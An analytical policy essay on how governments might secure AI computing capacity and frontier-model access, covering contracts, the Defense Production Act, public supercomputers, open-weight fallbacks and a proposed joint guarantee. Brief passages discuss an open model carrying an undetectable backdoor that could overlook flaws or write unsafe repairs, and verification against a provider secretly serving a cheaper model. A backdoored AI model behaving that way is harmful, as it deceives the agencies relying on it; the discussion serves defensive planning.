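The supply of compute in a given year depends mostly on chips and data centres ordered earlier. Mint reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year from a single company. Anthropic also has deals worth $150 billion to $175 billion with no fixed dollar commitment. Its suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, the cloud companies an agency would naturally turn to, and some of its suppliers are also its investors.

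Suppose a cloud company will have 100,000 accelerators ready next year and has already promised 85,000 of them under long-term contracts. Later buyers compete for the remaining 15,000. If they want 30,000 in total, half their demand will go unmet, and a government agency that wants only 1,000 could still miss out. The agency can outbid the other buyers, wait for new data centres, or use the law to move ahead of them.

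Long commitments can also help a late buyer. If demand for AI fell, companies still paying for machines they no longer needed would want to rent them out, and an agency could find plenty of cheap capacity. An agency would be unwise to count on this, since it is likely to need capacity most when everyone else does.

Federal budgets make it hard to buy early. The stopgap law that has funded the government since 1 October keeps most programmes at the previous year's level, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). It runs out on 11 December, or sooner if Congress passes full-year budgets. An agency that wanted to sign a three-year contract this autumn would have had about ten weeks of assured funding, with little new money.

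Several official plans cover government computing but give little detail about quantity. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposes spot and forward markets for compute, like those for oil or grain. In a forward market, an agency could fix a price now for capacity it will receive next year. In a national security memorandum of June 2026, Trump asked officials to produce a roadmap within 90 days for ensuring "adequate access" to advanced computing, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal analysis. The memorandum mentions high-security computing facilities and a test range for AI, which suggests the administration is thinking of its own machines as well as rented ones.

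OpenAI's proposed federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), comes closest to a developer's offer of reserved capacity. It says that "strategic compute capacity" would let the United States evaluate, govern and deploy frontier systems when national security demands it. The passage is about export controls and investment in infrastructure, so the phrase may refer to the country's total stock of chips rather than a reserve for the government. OpenAI does not say how much capacity it means, who would own it or how the government would get it.

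The framework is more specific about testing, and calls for the Commerce Department's testing office to have classified computing, either on dedicated machines or through agreements with other agencies or commercial providers. The office would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. If it missed the deadline for lack of hardware or staff, the developer could release the model before testing was finished. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) adds that the government's secure computers are of limited use for testing until agencies arrange the necessary clearances and data sharing, which they have not yet done in a usable form.

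### Standby contracts

A standby contract is cheaper because the company keeps using its machines as usual until the government declares an emergency. The company then hands over an agreed amount of capacity within an agreed time. The government pays a small fee every year and a higher price when it activates the contract.

The Pentagon has a similar arrangement with airlines, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines commit aircraft that the military can call up in a crisis, and in return they are eligible for its peacetime business. AI companies could accept the same bargain. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommends agreements between the Defense Department and cloud providers to secure priority access to computing in a national emergency. This is the clearest public proposal of its kind, though it leaves the amount of computing and the notice period to the agreements. Because it concerns computing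 in general, it might not cover a developer's internal models.

The company in the earlier example could run 20,000 agents at once. If it promised the agency 5% of that capacity within an hour of a call, the agency would get 1,000 agents. That could be very useful during a cyberattack if the agency already has accounts, cleared staff and tested software. If it has never run more than 40 agents before, it will probably spend the first days of the emergency learning how to use so many.

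Standby capacity does little for continuous work, such as searching old government software for flaws. It is also a poor check on company insiders. Someone has to tell the company when an emergency begins, so if the threat came from insiders, they would be among the first to know that the government was responding.

### Conditions on federal land, permits and finance

AI companies need land, electricity and building permits, and the federal government controls some of each. It could offer a site or a loan on condition that the company set aside, say, 2% of the finished data centre's capacity for public use. The government would trade something it already has, without spending money from its annual budget. The company would know about the obligation before it built, so it could install extra chips instead of taking capacity from other users.

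The closest proposals would require something other than reserved capacity from companies. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggested "Special Compute Zones", in which the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large data centres. In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign spies. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because each fears falling behind the others. The same bargain could include a share of inference capacity for the government, but IFP doesn't propose this.

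Both recent presidents have wanted data centres on federal land. President Biden's order on AI infrastructure, published by GovInfo, lists the government's use of AI for national security among its reasons. President Trump's order, in the text on CounselStack, refers to using federal land "in service of the prosperity and security of the American people". These statements of purpose do not give any agency a right to capacity. No public proposal seems to require companies to give the government a share of inference in return for land, permits or finance.

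That is a little surprising, because this method addresses both the budget and the displacement of other users. Its main drawback is delay, since a condition attached to a new site provides no capacity until the site opens. Companies can also avoid the condition by building on private land. If the terms are too demanding, companies will not build the data centres, and the government will get no capacity from them.

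### Compulsory priority under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to give the president control over industrial supplies. Title I, which covers priorities and allocations, lets the government place rated orders, meaning orders with an official priority rating. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a note to contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that a company has to fill rated orders before unrated ones, and higher-rated orders before lower-rated ones. If an agency placed a rated order for 10,000 tokens per second, it would get its tokens first and ordinary customers would share the remaining capacity.

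In an allocation, the government decides how companies must divide the supply of something among its uses. This is a broader measure than moving one buyer up the queue. For example, the government could tell cloud companies to keep one share of their accelerators for defence and another for hospitals.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the legal test for using Title I. The president must consider the measure necessary or appropriate for national defence. He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Anthropic's statement that demand exceeds its supply of compute would help to show scarcity. The disruption finding is easier to make for a large order, because an agency that wants only 200 agents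 could probably buy them on the market.

The Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them in November until 30 January 2026, and the annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. This autumn's stopgap law extended them again. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the date to 11 December 2026. That text dates from August, before the final votes, but the administration was still announcing new uses of the Act in October.

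H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. An agency could then use a rated order for the routine repair of government software only if one of those declarations covered it. The bill had no Senate counterpart in August. The annual defence bill, which carried an earlier extension, is also stuck in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

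### Whether the Act has reached AI

No publicly known rated order or allocation has covered cloud computing or the use of an AI model. Rated orders are common in defence contracting and attract little attention, so some may have gone unreported. The Act was also the legal basis for the rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that required AI companies to report to the government, which gave the government information but no computing capacity.

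Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to invoke the Act in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the permitted uses of Claude, and to use the software without the company's agreement. Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts thought this would be unprecedented and open to challenge in court. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen the supply chain designation instead.

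The law remains unsettled because no court ruled on the threat. Lawfare argued at the time that the legality of an order depends on what the government demands. An order for more capacity on a model the company already sells would look much like an ordinary rated order. An order for the same model without its usage limits would be for a different product. An order for an internal model would be harder still to justify, since the company doesn't sell it. The Act therefore looks most useful for securing capacity on released models, though a government guarantee is least needed there.

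Other writers would apply the Act to hardware. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed using it to buy GPUs for a public cloud ahead of other buyers. IFP suggested rated contracts for the gas turbines and transformers that data centres need. Both proposals would increase the supply of compute, but neither would reserve capacity for an agency on existing machines.

Title III of the Act funds purchases, loans and subsidies, but the ordinary limits are small by AI standards. The table compares them with the SpaceX contract.

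| Limit or request | Amount | Time it would pay for SpaceX's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and subsidies for one shortage without an act of Congress | $50 million | a little over a day |
| Unspent money the Act's fund may carry from year to year | $750 million | 18 days |
| Pentagon's request for the Act in fiscal year 2027 | $30.4 billion | two years |

The 2027 request is large, but the main items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. Recent uses of the Act have also been outside computing. Trump invoked it for weapons in June, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, and for fuel refining in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

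The June memo used a part of the Act that lets companies and the government make voluntary agreements for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. Such agreements could suit AI better than compulsion. Cloud companies and developers could use them to agree which companies would supply capacity in an emergency and whose customers would wait. That part of the Act is also one of the few that never expire, so a standby plan based on it could remain in force if the rest of the Act lapsed.

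Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. This criticism is especially relevant to AI because a president who can move his orders to the front of every AI company's queue is better placed to lead the kind of coup that Forethought describes. A guarantee meant to prevent the concentration of power would need to limit who can issue such orders, and perhaps to give Congress or the courts some of the capacity.

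### Machines that stand idle

A reserve for emergencies will be idle most of the time. If an agency pays for capacity all year but uses it only a tenth of the time, each hour of use costs ten times the contract's hourly rate, and other customers wait for chips that nobody is using.

The usual solution is for the agency to lend out its idle capacity while keeping the right to recall it. If the company uses the machines for the other 90% of the time and credits the agency with 40% of the normal price for that time, the agency gets back $36 million. Its net cost falls to $64 million, which is still 6.4 times the contract price for each hour it uses.

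A company that lends out reserved capacity must be able to take it back quickly. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic already works like a loan that can be called in, but the 90 days' notice is too slow for responding to a cyberattack. The best borrower is someone running the same model as the agency, because the company can then return the capacity by changing the two users' quotas. Long training runs are harder to interrupt because they may occupy thousands of chips at once, and the company would have to save the run's progress and load another model before the agency could start.

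The borrower should also be able to manage without the machines. A hospital that relies on borrowed capacity will protest when it loses it, and officials may hesitate to take it back. Overnight jobs and small experiments are better uses for it. An agency could recall its capacity for a few hours every month as a drill, which would keep borrowers from depending on it and test whether the company can provide it on request.

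### Who gives up the compute

When a company's chips are all busy, capacity for the government has to be taken from other uses. Paying customers account for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, so if the company took 1% of its total compute from them, they would lose at least 3.7% of their capacity. If it took the same amount from training, research and internal use, that work would lose at most 1.5%. During a widespread cyberattack, some of the customers who lost capacity might be banks and power companies using the same model to defend themselves.

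Gan compares these two sources in the model of compute allocation introduced earlier, asking which should give up compute for safety research (work that makes AI less likely to cause harm). In the model, a company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research (improving its models), 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With this split, it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

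The square root that governs the pace of research in this model also governs the value of the service to customers. If the company cuts a group's share, what remains is

remaining service or pace = √(new share ÷ old share)

The table applies Gan's equations to a transfer of 5 percentage points.

| Source of the compute | Immediate effect | Arrival of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, from 45% to 40% | Service falls by 5.7% | Unchanged |
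| Capability research, from 50% to 45% | Research slows by 5.1% | 0.6 months later |

Customers lose something whether the compute for extra safety research comes from them or from capability research. Slower capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the final model exists. Gan's condition depends on how much of the company's compute could serve customers at that point. If the share is more than 63.5%, finishing early is worth a lot to customers, and they lose less if the company takes compute from them now. Below 63.5%, they lose less if the company takes it from capability research.

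This threshold depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes a single company and a regulator that can see and enforce how the company divides its compute. The danger is loss of human control over AI. Gan sets its probability at 75% for a company going at full speed, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that safety research reduces this danger and that the danger ends when the final AI model is complete. Gan presents the results as consequences of that scenario, not as an estimate of the real risk.

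The answer also depends on how the compute is initially divided. If capability research takes more than about 64% of it, research becomes the cheaper source even when customers could use everything it frees. Gan points out that Anthropic's share for everything other than paying customers is above that level, at 73% or more. But that share also includes free users, safety research and the company's own agents, so capability research alone could be above or below 64%.

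The 63.5% figure doesn't apply to government use because it depends on how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, and an agency searching its networks for flaws isn't doing that research. The harms of diverting compute still apply. Taking a little from customers hurts them immediately but delays nothing, while taking a little from research delays progress by a few weeks. Each further cut to the same group does more harm than the last, so a large allocation should probably draw on both.

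A government that wants to be a counterweight to company insiders has a further reason to prefer taking compute from the company's research, because doing so slows the growth of the insiders' lead as well as giving the government more capacity. Taking compute from customers leaves the research as fast as before. The company will usually prefer to take it from customers, and if the contract doesn't specify a source, it may well choose free users or its smallest customers. An agency that cares about the source has to name it in the contract and needs some way to check.

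### The company still runs the machines

When an agency reserves capacity on a company's computers, the company still controls them. Its staff may be able to read what the agency's agents are doing, and they can slow the agents down, change the model or switch it off. Even if they cannot read the work, they can see how much of it there is, so they would know that something had happened if the agency's use rose tenfold overnight.

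Separate machines reduce the problem because the operator can restrict access to cleared staff and keep other customers out. Oracle, for example, runs 10 cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers, according to ExecutiveGov's report on the Pentagon's 2026 agreements to bring AI into classified environments. The agency still depends on the developer for new versions of the model.

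Contracts can forbid the company to use the government data it sees. A 2025 U.S. House bill, the *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act*, would require Pentagon contracts with cloud and model providers to give the government exclusive rights to access and use its own data. That would deter an honest company from training on military files, but it would not stop a disloyal employee from looking at them.

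Technical protection is more reliable where it exists. Some accelerators can keep data encrypted while they work on it, so the operator cannot read it, though the operator can still turn off the power. IFP reported in 2025 that NVIDIA's newest chips could keep data encrypted in this way across a single rack of servers, but not yet robustly enough for a whole cluster.

Using several companies is the best defence against interruption. An agency with half its capacity at each of two developers keeps half if one cuts it off. It can also use one company's model to investigate the other, since an agency that suspects a company's insiders can hardly rely on that company's machines to examine them. This works as long as the two models are roughly equal. In the case that most worried Forethought, one company is so far ahead that no rival's model is a good substitute. The government would then need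 the leading model itself, on machines that the company's staff cannot watch or turn off.

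## Publicly owned computers as an alternative

Governments already own large computers, which an AI company cannot turn off. Public compute, meaning computers that a public body owns or pays for and allocates, could therefore free an agency from depending on a company's data centre. But public bodies bought nearly all of these computers for science, and few have ever hosted a company's frontier model.

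### What is running and what is planned

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since January 2024, provides computing to American researchers who cannot afford much of their own. It combines machines at universities and national laboratories with credits and services from companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it in partnership with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

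The NAIRR Pilot's hardware is modest. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026), a January talk by one of the pilot's coordinators, lists five machines with a total of 1,360 NVIDIA H100-class accelerators. The pilot also has about 900 A100s, which are a generation older, and hundreds of chips older than that.

In September 2026, the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent programme. The centre will run a single portal, train users and coordinate the owners of the machines (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award's terms exclude buying infrastructure, so it adds no accelerators, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

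The Department of Energy has larger machines. Its newest, Lux, opened to users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators. About half of its time goes to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI, and the rest goes to AMD and paying partners.

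Two bigger machines should follow at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised Equinox for 2026, with 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice is much less certain. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for it, where it will be located and what research it will be used for.

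The department is also building the American Science Cloud, which ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* calls the cornerstone of the programme. Because the cloud is a platform for sharing the laboratories' computing and data, much of its capacity is probably already counted in machines such as Lux.

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two computers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge. Isambard-AI opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Academics and small companies apply for time on both computers. The British government said in 2025 that it wanted twenty times as much capacity by 2030.

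The European Union's AI factories are centres that offer computing time and advice, especially to start-ups and small businesses, and most of them rely on publicly funded supercomputers. The largest of these is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 GH200 chips. It ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. In 2025, the European Commission proposed up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 accelerators each.

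The table compares these machines with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre for its Grok models. Epoch AI estimated its power at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, which is enough for about 470,000 accelerators if each draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| System | Accelerators | Status | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, newest chips | 1,360 | Running | US researchers and teachers |
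| Lux | about 4,000 | Running | Genesis Mission, AMD, paying partners |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | Running | UK researchers and small companies |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | Running | European researchers and companies |
| Equinox | 10,000 | Announced for 2026 | US laboratories |
| Solstice | 100,000 | Planned | US laboratories and industry partners |
| One EU gigafactory | about 100,000 | Planned | European developers and researchers |
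| Colossus 2 | perhaps 470,000 | Running | SpaceX |

On that assumption, Colossus 2 has over a hundred times as many accelerators as Lux, and even Solstice would have about a fifth as many as Colossus 2. These counts treat older and newer chips as equal, which overstates the relative computing power of the older public machines.

### How many agents a public machine could run

Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates it. Each node is a server with eight accelerators.

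3,500,000 node-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 400 nodes running all year

400 nodes ÷ 2 = 200 nodes, or 1,600 accelerators, for the Genesis Mission

NVIDIA reports that a GB300 supports 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. If an MI355X supported half as many, 1,600 MI355X chips would support about 46,000 agents, more than Anthropic's 30,000. If a frontier model needed ten times as much hardware per agent, the same chips would support about 4,600. Both figures are estimates, not measurements of Lux, and the scientists would have to give up their half of the machine while the agents ran.

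The NAIRR pilot's 1,360 newest accelerators would together support only about 1,900 agents, even if each supported 1.4, the rate for the slightly better H200.

A supercomputer's place in the world ranking is a poor guide to how well it runs AI models. The ranking is based on speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations need, while AI models can run on much less precise numbers. Lux ranks fourteenth, with about a sixth of the speed of Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory. But its peak speed is 40,000 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, about 126 times its 64-bit peak of 317 petaflops. A country can therefore own several of the world's fastest computers and still have little hardware that suits a frontier model.

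### Getting the model onto the machine

A government that owns the accelerators still needs the model's weights, and it cannot easily compel a developer to supply them. The access provisions of Executive Order 14409, for instance, cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model without permission or payment. A developer could either give officials the weights to run themselves or install the model and have its own staff control it.

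How much independence the agency gains depends largely on who runs the model. If government staff run it, the company cannot watch the agents or switch them off, but it has to trust the government to protect the weights. If company staff run it, the weights are safer from the company's point of view, but the agency is exposed to interference from the company insiders it wanted to check. Encrypting the weights while the chips use them could reduce this conflict, but a company that holds the decryption keys might be able to stop the model by withholding them.

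OpenAI has already placed a model on a government machine. In January 2025 it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory with 2,560 GH200 chips. Researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it. The announcement included no figure for tokens or agents and no commitment to give the laboratories OpenAI's internal models. The deal shows that a leading developer will agree to this kind of arrangement, at least for a trusted customer and a model that it also sells.

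The model must also fit in the machine's memory.

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K3, the open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory if each weight takes half a byte. A Lux node has eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, so the model fits with about 0.9 terabytes left for the agents' caches. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 0.64 terabytes, so the model would need three such servers.

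Software can be as much of an obstacle. Engineers tune the programs that serve a model to a particular type of chip, and Lux uses AMD's ROCm software rather than NVIDIA's. A developer that serves its models on NVIDIA chips would have to retune those programs before the models ran efficiently on Lux. Equinox and Solstice would suit that developer better, since the business news site Verdict reports that their design uses NVIDIA's software for training and serving frontier models. A developer whose newest model runs only on Google's chips would have to adapt it to run on any of these computers.

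The site also has to be secure enough for the government's data and the developer's model weights. OLCF says it plans to add the controls Lux needs for export-controlled technical data and personal health records, but those controls fall well short of what classified work requires. Lux also has outside users, including AMD and its partners, and a developer might not want its weights on a machine they use.

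Government sites with stronger security tend to lack speed and scale. IFP, a think tank, pointed out in 2025 that existing high-security data centres, such as those for classified work, are designed for confidentiality and controlled access instead. It wanted the government to build a pilot data centre that was highly secure and suitable for advanced AI.

These preparations also take time, which matters most for internal models. If company staff get models about two months before the public and an installation takes three months, the staff will usually have moved on to another model before the agency can use the first one. A government that wants the newest model would need an agreement covering each new version, with engineers and security reviewers ready before it arrives.

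### Scientific projects and continuous service

Scientists usually get time on public research computers by applying for a specific project. They explain what the project will do and how much computing it needs, other scientists judge the proposal, and successful applicants receive a fixed amount. At NAIRR, reviewers meet roughly monthly. According to Dahan, a decision takes up to three months and setting up access takes another one to three weeks, after which the researcher has a year to use the award. Small projects can take a quicker route, with a two-week review, to get one machine for up to three months.

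Federal, state and local agencies may apply to NAIRR, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. But NAIRR requires open publication of results and lists each project's leader on its website. An agency could use the programme to study how well AI repairs software, but could hardly use it to search its own networks for flaws.

Once a project has its award, its work normally runs in batches. The user submits a job, specifying how many nodes it needs and for how long, and a scheduler program starts it when enough nodes are free. When the job ends, the nodes go to the next user. This works well for a twelve-hour simulation that can wait a few days, but badly for agents, which need the model to be available at every step.

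Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, describe how most computing allocations fit poorly with the way theorists use AI. They are physicists who want the Genesis Mission to support AI in their field, so they have an interest in looser allocation rules, but they know the current ones well. Theorists often work with AI in long, exploratory sessions with no guaranteed result. Most allocations depend on promised outcomes, and by that standard much of the exploration counts as wasted computing.

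Fleming and colleagues also distinguish the hardware that runs the model from the computing environment in which the agent works. The agent has to open files, query data and run the programs it writes, and it does this on hardware other than the chips that generate its tokens. A laptop is enough for small jobs, but for larger ones the physicists report an unmet need for computing that researchers can easily get and experiment on.

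Older scientific machines could supply some of these environments. Cirrus, a British research computer separate from the AI Research Resource, has 184,320 ordinary processor cores, according to Cirrus (2026). At four cores per agent, it could run about 46,000 environments. It could not serve a frontier model at a useful speed, so the agents would need a fast, secure connection to a model running elsewhere.

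A fixed allocation is also awkward for an agency whose needs rise suddenly. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 node-hours on Lux for a year, enough to run about 11 nodes, or 91 accelerators, continuously. If it responds to a cyberattack by using ten times as many for a month, it will use about 83,000 node-hours and have about 17,000 left for the other eleven months.

The technical part of this problem is getting easier. The Vanguard USA reports that Lux runs both Slurm, a batch scheduler, and Kubernetes, which can keep a service running and restart it when it fails. It also reports that the laboratory intends to use the machine for inference and agents as well as simulation. Lux could therefore host a continuously available model if the people who allocate its time wanted one. Fleming and colleagues think the American Science Cloud should take on the open-ended work that the older rules exclude,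 and they want the laboratories to change those rules too.

The paid half of Lux already has more suitable terms. OLCF lets proprietary projects start in any month and run for six months to five years, and it describes this half as open to public- and private-sector partners. An agency with money might therefore be able to buy a steady share of a government machine, much as it would rent computing from a company, though it would compete with AMD and other customers for time.

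### Independence from whom

The best argument for public compute is that the government can still use it if a supplier refuses service, fails or cannot be trusted. Public ownership also lets researchers study how models work without paying commercial prices, which is a large part of NAIRR's purpose.

A publicly owned machine can still depend heavily on companies. AMD paid part of the cost of Lux and has a claim on half its computing time. NAIRR's list of model services includes Anthropic and OpenAI. In January 2026, contributions from Amazon, Google and one of NVIDIA's cloud services were paused. The model on a public machine is also usually a company's product. If the developer stopped supplying new versions, the agency would keep its computers, but its model would become increasingly outdated.

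Public ownership also does not protect one branch of government from another. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation both answer to the president. A president attempting the kind of coup that Forethought describes could order the department to take computing time away from anyone investigating him. Argonne's list of eligible NAIRR applicants does not name courts or legislatures. A legislature that wanted its own means of checking both the companies and the president would need its own computer or computing time that the executive could not reassign.

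One percent of the Genesis Mission's half of Lux is 16 accelerators, which would support about 46 to 460 agents on the rough figures above. That is probably enough for a congressional office to test a company's claims about its model, or for experts advising a court to examine disputed code, but far too little to defend federal networks against thousands of hacking agents.

### Cost, age and other users

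Public machines that could match a company's research computing would cost far more than governments now spend. Tom's Hardware puts the Energy Department's deal with AMD at $1 billion for two supercomputers, Lux and the larger Discovery, which should arrive in 2028. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over nine days at its third-quarter rate of about $108 million a day. This comparison slightly understates what the government gets for its money, because it can use a computer it buys for years, while Anthropic mostly pays for a period of use.

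But chips quickly become less useful for AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR's first set of machines had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s. The machines contained roughly 29,000 accelerators, so on average each had about a sixth of the computing power of an H100. Many of them were in Summit, which was once the fastest computer in the world and is not on Dahan's 2026 list.

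The companies also keep adding capacity, while a public machine stays the same size. If Anthropic's capacity grew 3.8 times a year, as its spending on compute has, a public machine with a tenth of that capacity when it opened would have less than 3% after a year and under 1% after two. Delays make this worse. ORNL had expected to deploy Lux in early 2026, but it opened in mid-November.

Scientists already want more time on public supercomputers than is available. Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that demand at Australia's two national supercomputing centres reached a record for 2026, with 245 applications. In the United States, the Genesis Mission has 297 projects in its first year. If they shared the mission's half of Lux equally, each would get about five accelerators. Any large allocation for security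 agencies would take computing time from scientific work, and the first projects on Lux include research on fusion plants, new alloys and river forecasts.

Sharing with scientists has one advantage over a reserve on company computers. Many scientific jobs can stop and restart from a saved point, so researchers could use an agency's idle capacity and give it up when the agency needs it. To avoid disputes during an emergency, someone would have to decide in advance which jobs stop first and how scientists get the lost time back.

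### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government doesn't need a company's consent to run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. No company can take the model back, and the government can keep its data on its own machines. Fleming and colleagues add that these models cost much less to use than frontier models and that the hardware can also support other scientific work.

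They do not consider open models good enough to replace frontier ones. They have found open models noticeably less useful for theoretical physics, and they cite a common rule of thumb that open models are six months to a year behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured a shorter average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Both figures may be reasonable, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in research that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI's estimate is also a year old.

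A government that relied on open models would be roughly five months behind company staff by Epoch AI's figure, or eight to fourteen months behind by the physicists' rule of thumb. Both estimates include the staff's two-month head start.

How much that matters depends on the task. Fleming and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to find the tasks that a cheaper model can do reliably, so that researchers can keep their frontier access for the rest. An agency could do the same and use an open model to search old software for well-known kinds of flaws. The agency could not count on that model to find what an insider's newer model had found, and attackers need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

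IFP warns that an open model may contain a backdoor, a hidden change that alters its behaviour under conditions an attacker has chosen, and that nobody can reliably detect one. Running the model on an isolated government network would keep it from sending data out, but the model could still overlook certain flaws or write unsafe repairs. The concern is practical because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 both come from Chinese companies. IFP proposes supporting American open models, partly by having NAIRR host them for free.

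A free model still needs expensive chips to run. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends planning public access to computing for inference as well as for development. Without such access, an open licence is of little use to people who have no suitable machines, or to an agency that has downloaded a model as a precaution but never arranged anywhere to run it.

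An agency can keep an open model running on public compute, give it some of the routine work, and move more work to it if a company withdraws. During the June suspension of Mythos 5, such an agency would have kept working with a weaker model for nearly three weeks. The switch would be easiest if the agency's tools and tests already worked with both models, since prompts and software written for one model often need changes to work well with another.

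## How large a guarantee of model and capacity would have to be

A contract for reserved capacity may cover only models that a company already sells, and a public computer may have no frontier model to run. A joint guarantee would promise an agency both the company's newest model and enough capacity to use it. The argument about scale does not establish how much capacity an agency needs or whether a government has to match the company.

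### Terms of a joint guarantee

The table combines terms drawn mostly from separate sources into one set, with numbers chosen for illustration. The America First Policy Institute's access requirement covers the model and its timing, the Defense Production Act covers priority, and several groups have proposed rules on how companies divide their compute.

| Term | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
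|---|---|---|
| Model | Every model that staff use for the company's own work | The company offers only released models |
| Timing | Within seven days of first internal use | A deadline tied to release never arrives for a model that stays internal |
| Capacity | Output for 1,500 agents at 50 tokens per second each | The agency has a login but a low rate limit |
| Priority | Ahead of the company's own research when chips are busy | The company suspends the agency during a cyberattack |
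| Payment | The company's cost plus a fixed margin | The agency runs out of money before it runs out of capacity |
| Breach | Replacement capacity from the company's research, then fines | A refund arrives after the emergency |

A company could promise its newest model and then quietly send some of the agency's requests to a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible check. The company publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, and the software can prove that those weights produced a particular reply. The proofs take about 72 times as much GPU work as ordinary serving, so proving every reply would be impractical, but proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to the GPU work. If the company sent a tenth of the requests to the cheaper model, a random sample of 50 replies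 would almost certainly include one that the company could not prove.

FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers tested it on an open model, Llama 4 Maverick. It also can't show that the company's staff use the same model as the agency. An auditor would have to check that by comparing the committed weights with the ones running inside the company.

A government could also deal with timing by slowing the insiders down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) tentatively proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it for that research. An agency that needs three months to install a model would have plenty of time. But the rule would be a heavy burden on the companies, and it would not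 stop insiders from using a newer model for hacking or political strategy.

The annual cost of 1,500 agents depends heavily on the payment term. It would be about $296 million at customer prices and about $44 million at $3.38 an hour, the rough estimate of Anthropic's own cost. Congress would have to provide the money either way, and a company should not have to hold chips for an agency that has no budget to use them.

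The guarantee also has to bind the government, because the company does not break its promise if the Commerce Department suspends a model, as it did in June. The terms should specify whether agencies may keep using the model during a suspension and who can prohibit it.

### What four government tasks would need

At $197,000 per agent-year, the rate from the earlier price calculation, 100 agents cost about $20 million a year and 1,000 cost about $197 million. These are customer prices, so a guarantee priced at cost would probably be cheaper.

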